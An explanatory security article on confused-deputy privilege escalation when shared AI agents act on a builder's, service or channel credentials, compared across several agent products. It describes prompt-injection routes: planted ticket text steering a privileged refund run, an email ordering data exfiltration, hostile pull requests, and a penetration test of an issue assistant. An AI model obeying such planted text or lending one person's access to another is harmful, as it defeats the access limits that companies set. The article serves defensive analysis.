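# Privilege escalation through delegated triggering: when one user's request runs on another person's access

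## How a request from one person can run on another person's access

Privilege escalation means gaining the ability to do something in a computer system that its rules don't allow you to do. It often involves a stolen password or a software flaw, but privilege escalation through delegated triggering needs neither. It happens when one person lets a program use her access and a colleague with fewer rights can start that program, which then does things for the colleague that he could not do alone.

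Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the classic account of this problem, describes how a compiler destroyed a company's billing records while carrying out a user's request. The problem is getting attention again because office software now lets staff build AI agents with little programming, connect them to company systems and share them with colleagues. Microsoft (2026) lists ten configuration mistakes that it finds in such agents. One is running an agent on its builder's personal login, which Microsoft says results in privilege escalation.

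### Dana's refund agent

Dana is a finance manager and may issue refunds of up to 5,000 dollars. Sam works in customer support and may issue refunds of up to 100 dollars. The company's payment system enforces these limits by comparing the amount of each refund request with the limit of the account it comes from. If Sam logs in and enters a refund of 900 dollars, the system refuses it.

Support staff write to Dana all day about larger refunds, so she builds an agent. An agent here is a program in which a language model reads a request in ordinary words, picks an action and calls other software to carry it out. Dana's agent has one tool, which takes an order number and an amount and sends a refund request to the payment system. The payment system accepts requests only from recognized accounts, so the tool needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity. Dana connects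 the tool with her own login, checks that it works and shares the agent with the support team.

Sam messages the agent to ask for a 900-dollar refund on an order that arrived broken. The message is the trigger, which starts a run. A run is one execution of the agent, from its trigger to its last action. In this run, the model picks the refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount. The tool sends the request with Dana's credential. The payment system checks that 900 dollars is within the credential's 5,000-dollar limit and pays the refund.

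Sam is the requester, whose message caused the agent to act, and Dana is the access owner, whose permissions the agent used. The payment system correctly applied Dana's limit to Dana's credential, but no software compared 900 with 100.

Sam may have meant no harm. He may have assumed that the agent would refuse anything he was not supposed to have, or that Dana had approved his access by sharing it. Microsoft warns that people who do not know an agent's purpose may unintentionally trigger sensitive actions. It also warns that builders often create the exposure by accident, when they use their own login for convenience while testing and the published agent keeps it.

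Real products allow this arrangement. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's maker can add a tool that uses the maker's own credentials. According to Microsoft's documentation, an end user might then "perform actions that only the maker's account is permitted to do".

Instead of using her own login, Dana could have asked the IT department for a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. If that account has a refund limit of 5,000 dollars, Sam still gets his 900. The access owner is now the finance department, or whoever answers for the account. In an article on The Hacker News, the security company Wing Security describes shared agents that rely on service accounts or long-lived keys with wider permissions than any single user would need. The company sells a product against this risk, so it may overstate how common the practice is. Its explanation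 is plausible, though: one agent has to handle requests from many people with different jobs, and an account with narrow permissions would keep failing.

*Paradigm Regained*, an older paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, uses "permission" for what someone may do directly to an object and "authority" for the effects they can cause, either directly or through others. In its example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file, even though he has no permission to. Sam has permission to send messages to the agent, and through the agent he has authority over refunds of up to 5,000 dollars. An administrator who looked up Sam's permissions in the payment system would find a limit of 100 dollars and could wrongly conclude that he can't pay out more.

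### Hardy's compiler

Hardy sets his story at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, about eleven years before he wrote about it. He calls it nearly true, with inessential details changed.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A user started it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output.
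2. The staff wanted statistics on which features of the language people used. They changed the compiler so that it recorded them in a file called (SYSX)STAT.
3. To let the compiler write that file, they gave it a "home files license". The operating system allowed any program with this licence to write files in its own directory.
4. The company's billing records lay in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
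5. A user came to know that name and typed it in as the file for the debugging output.
6. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested to open the file for writing. The operating system found the licence and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy writes that the fundamental problem is that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources". By starting the compiler, the user lent it his own rights, which it should have used to write the debugging file, since that was the user's business. It should have used its licence to write the statistics, which were Tymshare's business. But when the compiler asked to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using, and the operating system accepted the request if either one covered it. The compiler could therefore use its licence to open a file the user had chosen. Hardy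 does not report whether the user meant to do damage, and his explanation does not depend on it.

This is why the case is called a "confused deputy". A deputy acts with authority that someone else has given them. In computing, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory had no such name when the programmers wrote that code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It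 became wrong when the staff added the licence for a different purpose, and nobody could have noticed without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Dana's refund agent can go wrong in the same way. It is harmless while only she uses it, but it becomes a problem when she presses "share", even though its code stays the same.

Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a system call, a request that a program makes to the operating system, that let the compiler "switch hats" and state which authority it was using. With the user's hat on, its request to open (SYSX)BILL would fail. This worked for two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more, and rights other than file access needed the same treatment. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a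 capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a user with no rights over the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

Dana's agent is in a worse position than the compiler, which held the user's rights and could in principle have used them. The agent holds only Dana's credential, so it can't act with Sam's rights however careful it is when it makes the payment. To respect Sam's limit, it would need either a credential of his or a record of the limit, and Dana's design provides neither.

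### The condition in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition for AI agents formally. A confused deputy occurs when an agent's action reaches a target and the following is true:

```
(s_user, s_target) ∉ R    and    (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R
```

- `R` is the list of permissions in the system, written as pairs. If the pair (a, b) is in R, then a may access or influence b. The sign ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in".
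- `s_user` is the authenticated user who started the task, that is, a person whose login the system has verified. The letter s stands for "source", the authors' word for anything that produces information, whether a person, a tool, a file or the agent itself.
- `s_agent` is the agent, which has permissions of its own.
- `s_target` is the resource that the action reaches.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it does administrative work there, so it runs the query.

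In Sam's case, `s_user` is Sam and `s_agent` is the refund agent, which has Dana's permissions in the payment system because it carries her credential. The result depends on `s_target`. If the target is the payment system, the condition does not hold, because Sam may issue small refunds and so has access to the system. If the target is a refund of 900 dollars, the condition holds, because R contains the agent's pair but not Sam's. A list that records only who may use which system is therefore too coarse to catch Sam's case. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit of software for building agents, makes the same distinction between exposing a refund tool to an agent and allowing a particular call with a particular amount.

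*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) defines a privilege as a pair of an operation and a resource, so "refund 900 dollars on this order" can be a privilege by itself. A confused deputy then requires that the user lacks the privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege because of that request. Gallo applies the definition to Hardy's compiler, where the privilege is writing to (SYSX)BILL.

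The fourth condition requires causation, which Siu and colleagues leave implicit. Suppose Dana had already told the agent to refund this customer 900 dollars, and Sam's message arrived a minute later and changed nothing. Sam wanted the refund and lacks the privilege to issue it, and the agent has that privilege. But Dana's instruction caused the payment, so no escalation took place.

Gallo's definition also rightly doesn't mention language models, since an ordinary script can meet all four conditions. SC Media's *How the ‘Confused Deputy Problem’ has made a comeback*, a 2025 column by an executive of the access-control company BeyondTrust, describes such a script, which runs under a powerful service account and passes whatever a user typed into a privileged command.

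### Three ways a request reaches the agent

**The requester asks directly.** Sam sends the agent a message and the agent acts. Sam's identity is usually available, because he had to log in to the chat tool to write to the agent. The failure is that nobody used it to decide whether to allow the refund.

**The requester plants text that a privileged person's run later reads.** Suppose Dana never shares the agent, but every afternoon she tells it to work through the open refund tickets. In one ticket, Sam writes that finance has approved 900 dollars and that the agent should pay it with today's batch. Dana's message starts the run, which uses her access, but the model reads Sam's sentence and may follow it. A prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect when the text arrives through a document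 or web page that the agent processes. AppOmni, a security company, tested this with Now Assist, the agents inside ServiceNow's business software. AppOmni reports that by default these agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read.

The formal condition misses this case. Its first half fails because Dana, who started the task, may issue the refund. Siu and colleagues classify planted text as a separate attack, which requires that the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In their example, an agent summarising customer emails finds in one of them an order to send all customer data to an outside address. That clearly meets both requirements, but it is doubtful that Sam's ticket meets either, since Sam is an employee with a valid login and Dana asked for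 refunds to be paid from tickets. The framework may still catch the refund through another rule, which lets a value pass from its source to a destination only if R permits it. The figure of 900 came from Sam, and R gives Sam no right to influence a refund of that size. For that rule to work, though, the system would have to track which words in the run came from Sam.

Gallo's definition covers the ticket if writing in it counts as sending a request. Sam is then the requester, because his text caused the payment, even though Dana pressed the button.

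**The run starts with nobody present.** Dana sets the agent to go through the refund queue at two in the morning, when no one is logged in, so `s_user` has no obvious value. Siu and colleagues limit their framework to one agent acting for one authenticated user. There may still be a requester. If Sam's ticket is in the queue, he caused the refund just as he would have by asking for it in a chat. But he has no live login to check, and neither does Dana, whose permission is now a standing grant, given in advance for runs when she won't be there.

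The simplest remedy also needs a user to be logged in. Copilot Studio administrators can forbid builders to use their own credentials, so that every tool call must use the sign-in of the person talking to the agent. Microsoft's documentation warns that agents that start on a schedule or run in the background will fail under this setting, because no user is there to sign in. A builder who needs a nightly run therefore has a practical reason to store somebody's access in the agent.

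### Sharing and escalation

People often lend each other access, and programs exist largely to do things for people who could not do them directly, so a definition that counted every such program as an attack would be useless. Alan Karp, a computer scientist, gives an example in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a thread on a mailing list about capabilities. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file with its own permission and shows the visitor the contents. Read literally, the formal condition for a confused deputy is met, because the server uses access the visitor lacks to act for the visitor. But the owner put the page there for visitors to see, so this is not an attack.

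In the same thread, Mark Miller, Shapiro's co-author, supplies the missing element by describing the confused deputy as one form of excess authority, in which a participant's actual authority "exceeds the intended amount". The test then depends on what somebody meant to allow. Gallo's formalism allows for this, because a person's privileges may include operations they are entitled to cause as well as those they perform directly. If the company's rules entitle Sam to cause refunds of up to 1,000 dollars through the agent, then a 900-dollar refund is among his privileges and the first condition fails, even though his own limit in the payment system is still 100 dollars.

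The harder question is whose intention counts. Dana may have intended Sam to make the refund. She knows that support staff need larger refunds, she trusts him, and she shared the agent so that he could pay out 900 dollars without asking her. But the money belongs to the company, which gave her a limit of 5,000 dollars to use with her own judgement and gave Sam a limit of 100, perhaps so that a second person looks at anything bigger. Unless the company also let her pass her limit on, her consent does not make Sam's refund legitimate. Microsoft similarly complains that running an agent on its author's login weakens separation of duties, the practice of splitting a sensitive task between people so that no one of them can complete it alone.

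The reverse can also happen. The company might be willing to let support trigger refunds of up to 1,000 dollars through finance's tools, while Dana shared the agent on the understanding that people would use it for refunds under 250. Sam's 900-dollar refund then exceeds what Dana agreed to, and it is recorded under her name. So both the access owner, whose permissions the run uses, and whoever controls the resource must have intended to allow the specific request, including its amount and purpose.

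Often nobody has decided whether a person should be able to use an agent's access in this way. In an example from Wing Security's article on The Hacker News, a marketing department gives an agent broad access to customer data so that it can serve several roles. John, a new employee whose own access the company has deliberately kept narrow, asks the agent to analyse why customers leave, and it returns details about specific customers that he could not have looked up. According to the article, nothing was misconfigured and no policy was violated, but the exposure went beyond what the company originally intended. The story reads like an illustration and the article names no company, so it is weak evidence that this happens often. It does show where the test of intention is hard to apply, because the company had set permissions for John and for the agent according to what it intended for each,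 but had never considered the two together.

A system could avoid the guesswork by allowing an action only if the agent and the requester both have permission for it. That rule would block Sam's refund. It would also block the refund at the company that had decided to let support staff pay up to 1,000 dollars through Dana's agent, unless someone had recorded that decision where the check could read it. In Dana's current design, the payment system receives the same request at either company, a 900-dollar refund that is within the limit and uses Dana's credential.

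## Whose credentials a shared agent uses

Dana's refund tool has to send a credential to the payment system, but it doesn't have to be Dana's. The tool could use the requester's account, the builder's account, the agent's service account, or an identity that belongs to the chat channel where the requester writes. The payment system checks Sam's 900-dollar request against the limit for whichever credential the tool sends.

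Three products offer different mixes of these arrangements. Copilot Studio lets builders choose between the requester's credentials and their own. OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build in ChatGPT and can also use in the workplace chat service Slack, can run on the requester's account or a shared one. Anthropic's Claude Tag lets members of a Slack channel give work to the Claude model by writing "@Claude". In channels, Claude mostly uses accounts that an administrator has set up for it. Anthropic released Claude Tag in June 2026, still calls it a public beta, and has already changed some of its credential rules.

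### The requester's own account

In this arrangement Sam signs in to the payment system himself. In Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft, when a tool needs to act, the agent shows the user a login card or link unless the user already has a working session, for example from Microsoft Teams. Many such logins use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to their account without telling it their password. Sam logs in and approves the access, and the payment system issues a token that stands for him. The tool attaches that token to the refund request.

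The payment system refuses the 900-dollar refund because Sam's limit is 100 dollars. A refund of 80 dollars would go through. The agent needs no check of its own, because the payment system already enforces Sam's limit. Even if Sam persuades the model to ignore its instructions, the request still carries his token, so the same limit applies.

OpenAI calls its version an "end-user account". According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, builders choose the account type separately for each app the agent connects to. Dana could therefore let her agent look up orders through a shared connection but require the requester's own account for every refund.

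This arrangement defeats the purpose of Dana's agent, though, since Sam would still have to write to her about the 900 dollars. It also requires every user to have an account in every system that the agent uses on their behalf. If the company had not given support staff accounts in the payment system, even the 80-dollar refund would fail.

Nor does it stop planted text, because a run that Dana starts still carries her token when the model reads Sam's ticket.

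### The builder's account

This is Dana's original design. She signs in once, while building the agent, and the platform uses her connection in every later run, so Sam sees no login card and gets his 900 dollars.

Microsoft calls the builder a "maker", and its documentation describes two defaults that are easy to confuse. An administrator's policy determines which credentials makers may choose, and by default it allows both the end user's and the maker's. Within that policy, each connector or automated flow starts out with the end user's credentials, according to Microsoft's description of Copilot Studio's security scan. Dana has to switch the setting to "author authentication" herself, and the scan warns her before she publishes. The warning doesn't stop her, and she has a reason to want the change.

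An administrator can ban makers' credentials in one environment, which is a container for a company's agents and their data, or in a group of environments. Microsoft says the ban takes effect at once for existing agents as well as new ones. The next time Sam starts a conversation, he gets a login prompt, and his 900-dollar refund fails. The ban also covers Power Automate flows, which are fixed sequences of steps that an agent can call as a tool, so Dana can't get around it by moving the refund into a flow.

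Microsoft says the control blocks every type of stored credential, including API keys (secret codes that identify a program). A company that turns it on to keep Dana's login out of the agent also can't give the agent a service account with carefully limited access, and agents that run with nobody present stop working.

Microsoft's roadmap entry *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) lists September 2025 for the preview of this control and August 2026 for general release. According to a Microsoft notice republished by the company itelio, the release is set for 25 August 2026 and the blocking is off by default. Dana's design therefore remains possible wherever an administrator has not turned it on.

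Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a later safeguard that detects when an agent or flow relies on an unsafe identity, such as the maker's credentials, and prevents the maker from sharing that agent or flow. The customer notice, republished by itelio, says that the checks apply when makers design, publish and share, and it names privilege escalation as one of the risks. Microsoft scheduled the public preview for 24 July 2026 and planned the general release for September.

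This safeguard fits Dana's case better than a ban on makers' credentials, because it takes effect when she wants to share the agent with Sam and, according to Microsoft, still lets makers build and test within approved limits. But in August the roadmap still listed the feature as in development, and the planned date may slip, so administrators should confirm that it is active before relying on it.

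### A service account that belongs to the agent

In this arrangement, an administrator of the payment system creates an account for the agent and stores its key on the agent platform. Nobody signs in during a run, and the payment system receives the same credential no matter who made the request.

The result for Sam depends on the limit that the administrator gave the account:

- With a limit of 5,000 dollars, Sam gets his 900.
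- With a limit of 1,000 dollars, Sam gets his 900, but nobody can get 1,200 through the agent, including Dana.
- With a limit of 100 dollars, the payment system refuses Sam and would refuse Dana too.

The account lets the company set the agent's limits separately from Dana's, based on what it intends support staff to be able to do. If it has decided that they may cause refunds of up to 1,000 dollars, it can give the account that limit, and Sam's refund is then legitimate. If the agent ran on Dana's login instead, raising her limit to 20,000 dollars would also raise the limit on refunds Sam could trigger, probably without anyone noticing.

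The drawback is that the account gives every user the same access. If finance managers also use the agent and need to issue refunds of up to 5,000 dollars, the account must allow that, so Sam can issue them too. The company could build separate agents for support and finance, but then it would have to control who can use each one.

OpenAI's "agent-owned account" is a shared connection that lets people use an agent without signing in themselves. The account behind it may be a service account or the builder's personal account. OpenAI recommends a service account where possible and warns builders not to use a personal one unless they understand the risks. Administrators decide which members may publish agents with agent-owned connections, but the same permission covers both kinds of account. A builder who is given permission in order to use a service account can therefore also publish the agent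 with her own login. OpenAI warns administrators that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to act through it as its creator.

#### Why agents in Slack use shared connections

In ChatGPT, a workspace agent can use the connection of the person who runs it. In Slack, it generally relies on shared or builder-configured connections because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack cannot pause the run to authenticate each person who calls the agent. When Sam uses the agent in ChatGPT, he is already in the program that carries out the run, so it can stop before the refund, ask him to log in and continue. When he messages the agent in Slack, the connection to the payment system has to be ready before his message arrives. According to OpenAI's help page, every app connection must be a shared one before an agent can work in Slack.

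So an agent can become unsafe when its builder moves it. Suppose Dana first shares her agent in ChatGPT and sets the refund tool to use end-user accounts. Sam asks for a 900-dollar refund, and the payment system refuses. The support team prefers Slack, so Dana connects the agent to their channel, which requires switching the refund tool to a shared connection. Getting a service account from the IT department might take a week, while signing in with her own account takes a minute. If she uses her own account, the request that failed in ChatGPT now succeeds in Slack. OpenAI warns about this outcome and advises builders who use a personal account to keep the agent in a trusted channel of company employees and to limit what the connection can do.

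The reason OpenAI gives is a limit of its own design, not of Slack in general. *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), by the security company Tenable, points out that Slack's integration with GitHub, a service where programmers store code, uses each person's own GitHub token and so can access only what that person can. Tenable says that Slack's apps for the project-management tools Jira and Asana work the same way. If people link their accounts beforehand, the run doesn't have to pause.

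Builders can also narrow a shared connection with what OpenAI calls action constraints. A constraint might allow an agent to send email only to addresses at one company, or to read only one document. If the payment app supported this kind of constraint, Dana could cap the agent's refunds at 250 dollars, and the cap would apply to everyone. Constraints restrict the agent's requests but don't filter the results. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search can still return an email that contains the word.

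### An identity tied to a channel

In Claude Tag, Claude uses service accounts, and the channel determines which ones are available. Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app, works on GitHub as the Claude GitHub App and has its own account in every other tool that an administrator connects. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, each private channel has its own identity, while a workspace's public channels share one. An administrator can also attach connections to a single channel, so access can still differ between public channels.

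Administrators can connect any service that programs can reach over the web's HTTP protocol, so Dana's company could connect its payment system. If Sam then asks for his refund in the support team's channel, the request takes the following route, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

1. Sam writes "@Claude" and his request in the channel.
2. Claude starts work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for that thread. The sandbox contains none of the credentials that the administrator set up.
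3. Claude's refund request leaves the sandbox through a network gateway called Agent Proxy, which checks it against the rules for that channel.
4. If a rule matches, Agent Proxy attaches the credential that the administrator assigned to the channel and forwards the request.
5. The payment system compares 900 dollars with the limit of that account. Claude posts the result in the thread.

Sam never signs in to the payment system. The key stays outside the sandbox, so he can't trick Claude into revealing it. But he doesn't need the key, because Agent Proxy attaches it to any request that the rules allow.

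Suppose Claude's account in the support channel has a limit of 100 dollars, and its account in a private finance channel has a limit of 5,000. Sam's request fails in the support channel. Then Dana invites him to the finance channel to follow a discussion about a customer. If he sends the same request there, the payment goes through. The arrangement can also give people less access than they have themselves. If Dana asks for 900 dollars in the support channel, the payment fails, although her own limit is 5,000. Tenable counts this as a benefit, because nobody can bring their own privileges into a channel through Claude's accounts.

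The two limits exist only if an administrator sets them up. According to Anthropic, the first credential an administrator adds for a service on the general connectors page becomes active in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it. Further credentials for that service start switched off. An administrator who connects the payment system through an account with a limit of 5,000 dollars and changes nothing else has therefore given the support channel access to that account too.

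Administrators can restrict a credential to certain websites, paths and HTTP methods (types of request, such as reading or deleting). These restrictions could allow refunds and forbid deletions, but they could not block a 900-dollar refund while allowing an 80-dollar one if the amount is in the body of the request, where software usually puts it. Administrators therefore have to set the refund limit in the payment system, on the account that Claude uses.

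Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude in each tool instead of connecting their personal login, because anyone in the channel can use the credential through Claude. But Tenable reported in July that for services such as Google Drive, Claude reuses the OAuth credential of the administrator who connected the service. An administrator who signs in with a personal account therefore lets whole channels use that account's access through Claude, which is the same problem as with the builder's account.

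#### Direct messages and personal connectors

In a one-to-one direct message with Claude, if Sam has linked a Claude account, the session runs on that account with his own connections, so the payment system refuses the 900 dollars. Pull requests, which are proposals to change code on GitHub, still appear under the Claude app's name, but Claude can reach only the repositories that the user has connected.

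People who have not linked an account are an exception. By default, they can message Claude directly for a limited time at the company's expense. Anthropic says Claude then runs under its own identity, with the same access it would have in a channel that person created. If the payment account with the 5,000-dollar limit is active everywhere, Sam could probably get his 900 dollars through a direct message, but the same message would fail once he linked a Claude account.

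Claude also uses its own accounts in group direct messages, which it did not support in July.

Anthropic has since loosened the separation between channels and personal accounts. According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, a shared channel used only the accounts that an administrator had attached. By December, Claude could also use the asker's personal connectors, which are the tools they have linked to their own Claude account. Claude first shows the asker a prompt that only they can see. They can allow the work, allow it but review each result before Claude posts it, or decline. If they allow it, the work runs with their permissions and under their name, and requests from other people in the thread can't use the asker's connectors. Dana can now make a $900 refund from the support channel with her own account.

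Personal connectors can add to what Claude can do for someone, but they don't limit it. According to Anthropic, if a channel's account can open a document that the requester can't, Claude can still read and summarize it for them. A request therefore succeeds if either the channel's account or the requester's account covers it. The operating system in Hardy's story applied the same rule to the compiler. Claude Tag handles the two sources of authority more carefully, because it asks before using a personal connector and records that work under the person's name. But Sam doesn't need a personal connector in the finance channel, because Claude's own account is enough for his 900 dollars.

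Personal connectors can also disclose information, because everyone in the channel can see Claude's replies. Sam can read an answer that Dana obtained with her own access. Claude holds back results that look sensitive until the requester has reviewed them, but Anthropic notes that this check doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access.

### The dispute over channel identity

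Anthropic gives two reasons for abandoning the model in which an agent acts as the user. First, agents work alone for longer, scheduling their own tasks and responding to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Second, several people may direct the same work. In Anthropic's example, three engineers and a product manager debug a problem together in a channel, and no single person's permissions would be right all the time.

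The argument from autonomy shows that Claude needs its own account when nobody is there, but that doesn't justify ignoring Sam's permissions when he has just asked for something. The argument from shared work is convincing when four people shape one task, but a refund request usually comes from one person. Anthropic's later changes weaken it further, because Claude Tag now separates the requests in a thread by who made them when it uses personal connectors.

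Anthropic argues more convincingly that channel identity protects members' private files. If Claude used Dana's login in a channel, every member could ask it for things from her files. With its own accounts, Claude can reach only what an administrator has granted to that channel, and the company can end Claude's access everywhere by revoking one identity.

The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that a person may get more access through Claude than they have on their own. A member without direct access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access. Anthropic calls this unusual but thinks it is a necessary step for agents that work with whole teams. The design meets the formal condition for a confused deputy, so it is defensible only if the administrator who connected the repository to the channel meant to let every member use it through Claude.

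Critics doubt that administrators intend this. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls the result "authorization laundering" and gives the example of a product manager who triggers a software rollback that they could not run themselves. Borah argues that adding someone to a channel has become an access decision, although people join channels to stay informed or for convenience. An administrator may have connected the repository with five engineers in mind, and forty people may have joined the channel since.

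Tenable, however, states that an invitation to a channel gives the invited person no new permissions. The two claims are compatible under Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority. An invitation to the finance channel leaves Sam's permissions in the payment system unchanged at 100 dollars, but it gives him authority over refunds of up to 5,000. Tenable also says that companies should treat channel settings as part of access control. Anthropic similarly warns in its documentation that a set of connections attached to a public channel is available to anyone who joins, so the rules for joining become the effective access control. It advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels.

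Anthropic and its critics therefore agree on how the product behaves. They disagree about whether channel membership is a good enough basis for access. Anthropic suggests that administrators can limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may do. Escalation through the channel is then impossible, provided that the following holds:

```
C ⊆ P(m₁) ∩ P(m₂) ∩ … ∩ P(mₙ)
```

- `C` is the set of actions that Claude's accounts permit in the channel.
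- `P(m₁)` to `P(mₙ)` are the sets of actions that each member may perform alone.
- The sign ∩ means "what both sets have in common", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

In a channel with Sam and Dana, Claude could then issue refunds of up to 100 dollars. This is safe, but Dana gains little from it. Some channels also have no least-privileged member. If Sam can read support tickets but not the accounts, and an accountant can read the accounts but not the tickets, Claude could read neither. Each new member can also make the right-hand side smaller, while `C` stays the same until an administrator changes it, so an administrator would have to check the channel's access each time someone joined.

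Companies can also restrict who may use Claude at all. Anthropic's Enterprise plan lets them do this by role, while its Team plan only lets them limit use to members of their organization. Either restriction would determine whether Sam can write to Claude, but neither would block a 900-dollar request while allowing an 80-dollar one.

derivai, in *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, a newsletter post, objects that a contractor in a channel has the same access through Claude as a permanent employee. That is true if the contractor is a full member of the Slack workspace. If the company has admitted the contractor as a guest, which is Slack's more limited kind of account, Anthropic says that Claude by default doesn't answer anyone in that channel. An administrator can change this setting, and guests can then use the connections attached directly to the channel.

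Tenable compares Claude Tag with older automation, such as bots that release software from a chat channel, which also use one identity for everybody. The comparison is fair for credentials, but a release bot usually offers a few fixed commands that somebody reviewed in advance. Claude accepts requests in ordinary words and can combine several systems to answer them, so an administrator can less easily foresee what members will be able to do.

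Many of the critics sell products that compete with the controls built into Claude Tag. Borah works at Akto, which offers security software for AI agents, and proposes checking each action as it happens. Zenity argues that only control at runtime can stop an agent from exposing data, and Grip Security uses its article on Claude Tag to present its own governance product. Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with their remedies, but it matters less for their objection, since Anthropic describes the same behaviour. Anthropic has a commercial interest too. It says the teams that get the most out of Claude grant it generous access from the start, while its setup guide recommends read-only access for many kinds of tool.

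Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic through a vulnerability-reporting service on 30 June 2026. Anthropic replied the same day, explaining the access model, and two days later said it had passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. Anthropic has also announced a check on the requester's own permissions, but in December its documentation still stated that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked".

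### The four arrangements compared

With Sam's limit at 100 dollars and Dana's at 5,000, the four arrangements lead to these results:

| Whose identity the agent uses | What happens at sign-in | Credential that reaches the payment system | Sam's 900-dollar request | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's own account | Sam signs in, or the agent reuses his session | Sam's | The payment system refuses | Copilot Studio; workspace agents in ChatGPT; Claude Tag in direct messages from people with linked accounts, and through personal connectors in channels |
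| Builder's account | Dana signs in once, while building | Dana's | The payment system pays | Copilot Studio, unless an administrator blocks it; workspace agents with a personal login as the shared connection |
| Service account that belongs to the agent | An administrator stores a key, and nobody signs in during the run | The agent's | The payment system pays if the account's limit is at least 900 dollars | Workspace agents, in ChatGPT and in Slack |
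| Identity tied to a channel | An administrator assigns an account to the channel, and Sam only has to be allowed to use Claude there | The one assigned to that channel | The payment system pays if that account's limit is at least 900 dollars | Claude Tag in channels |

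## Who and what can set the agent off

Sam used Dana's refund limit by sending her agent a chat message. Companies also let emails, support tickets, changes to a code repository and webhooks (automatic messages one system sends another when something happens) trigger agents. Some of these can come from people outside the company. Programmers had this problem before AI agents, because strangers can also trigger the tools that test their code.

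### GitHub's pull_request_target event

On GitHub, anyone with a free account can open a pull request to propose a change to a public project's repository, but only the project's maintainers can accept it. Outsiders usually prepare the change in a fork, their own copy of the repository. Maintainers can set up workflows, scripts that GitHub runs after certain events, for example to test each proposed change. Some workflows need secrets, such as the key for publishing a new release.

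GitHub offers two events for this purpose:

- With `pull_request`, if the change comes from a fork, GitHub normally withholds the secrets and gives the workflow a token that can only read the repository. An outsider can start the workflow, but it holds little that they could misuse.
- With `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the workflow with the rights of the repository that would receive the change. The workflow can use the secrets, and its token may allow it to change the repository.

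Maintainers use GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger for jobs such as labelling outsiders' pull requests, which requires write access. GitHub takes the script from the project's own repository, so the outsider can't rewrite it. But if a maintainer's script downloads and runs the proposed code, perhaps to test it, the outsider's code runs inside a job that holds the project's secrets.

The outsider is the requester and the project is the access owner. GitHub identifies the account that opened the pull request, but anyone can register an account, so this proves little about the person. Maintainers can still use the event safely if the script treats the contribution as data and never executes it. That separation is harder to keep with an AI agent, because a model may follow instructions in any text it reads.

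Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a similar trigger. Its routines are saved tasks that run by themselves, and Anthropic describes one that starts when someone opens a pull request and reviews the code against the team's checklist. According to *Claude Code Routines*, a commentator's notes on the feature, a routine includes all the connectors on its creator's account by default, and Claude can use their tools without asking, even those that change data. If the creator keeps that default and the trigger accepts pull requests from the public, a stranger can start a run that has the creator's access to, say, email. To misuse that access, the stranger would still have to get the model to follow instructions in the pull request. Removing the connectors that a code review doesn't need limits the damage if that happens.

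### A penetration test of an issue assistant

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports what a stranger could do to an agent that reads GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page. The researchers, who work at IBM, carried out two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) in 2025, one of them on an issue assistant that they don't name. They compare its abilities with those of OpenDevin and GitHub's Project Padawan but tested neither, so their results on issue assistants cover a single product.

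The assistant worked as follows:

1. Someone with control of a repository installed the assistant, which created a set of special tags.
2. A person opened an issue. They needed only permission to view the code and post issues, which on a public project almost everyone has.
3. Someone with write access to the repository, whom the researchers call an owner, applied one of the tags.
4. The assistant sent the issue, its comments and a copy of the repository to one or more agents. They looked for the faulty code and proposed a repair, which the assistant posted as a comment.
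5. If the owner had enabled editing and applied the editing tag, agents also wrote the new code and submitted it for a developer to review.

The stranger could only write text, not start a run, but the owner started the run for them by tagging the issue. When the error described in an issue did not match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. A false report could therefore lead it to change its own copy of the code to match and recommend a harmful repair. The project itself stayed unchanged until a developer accepted the result.

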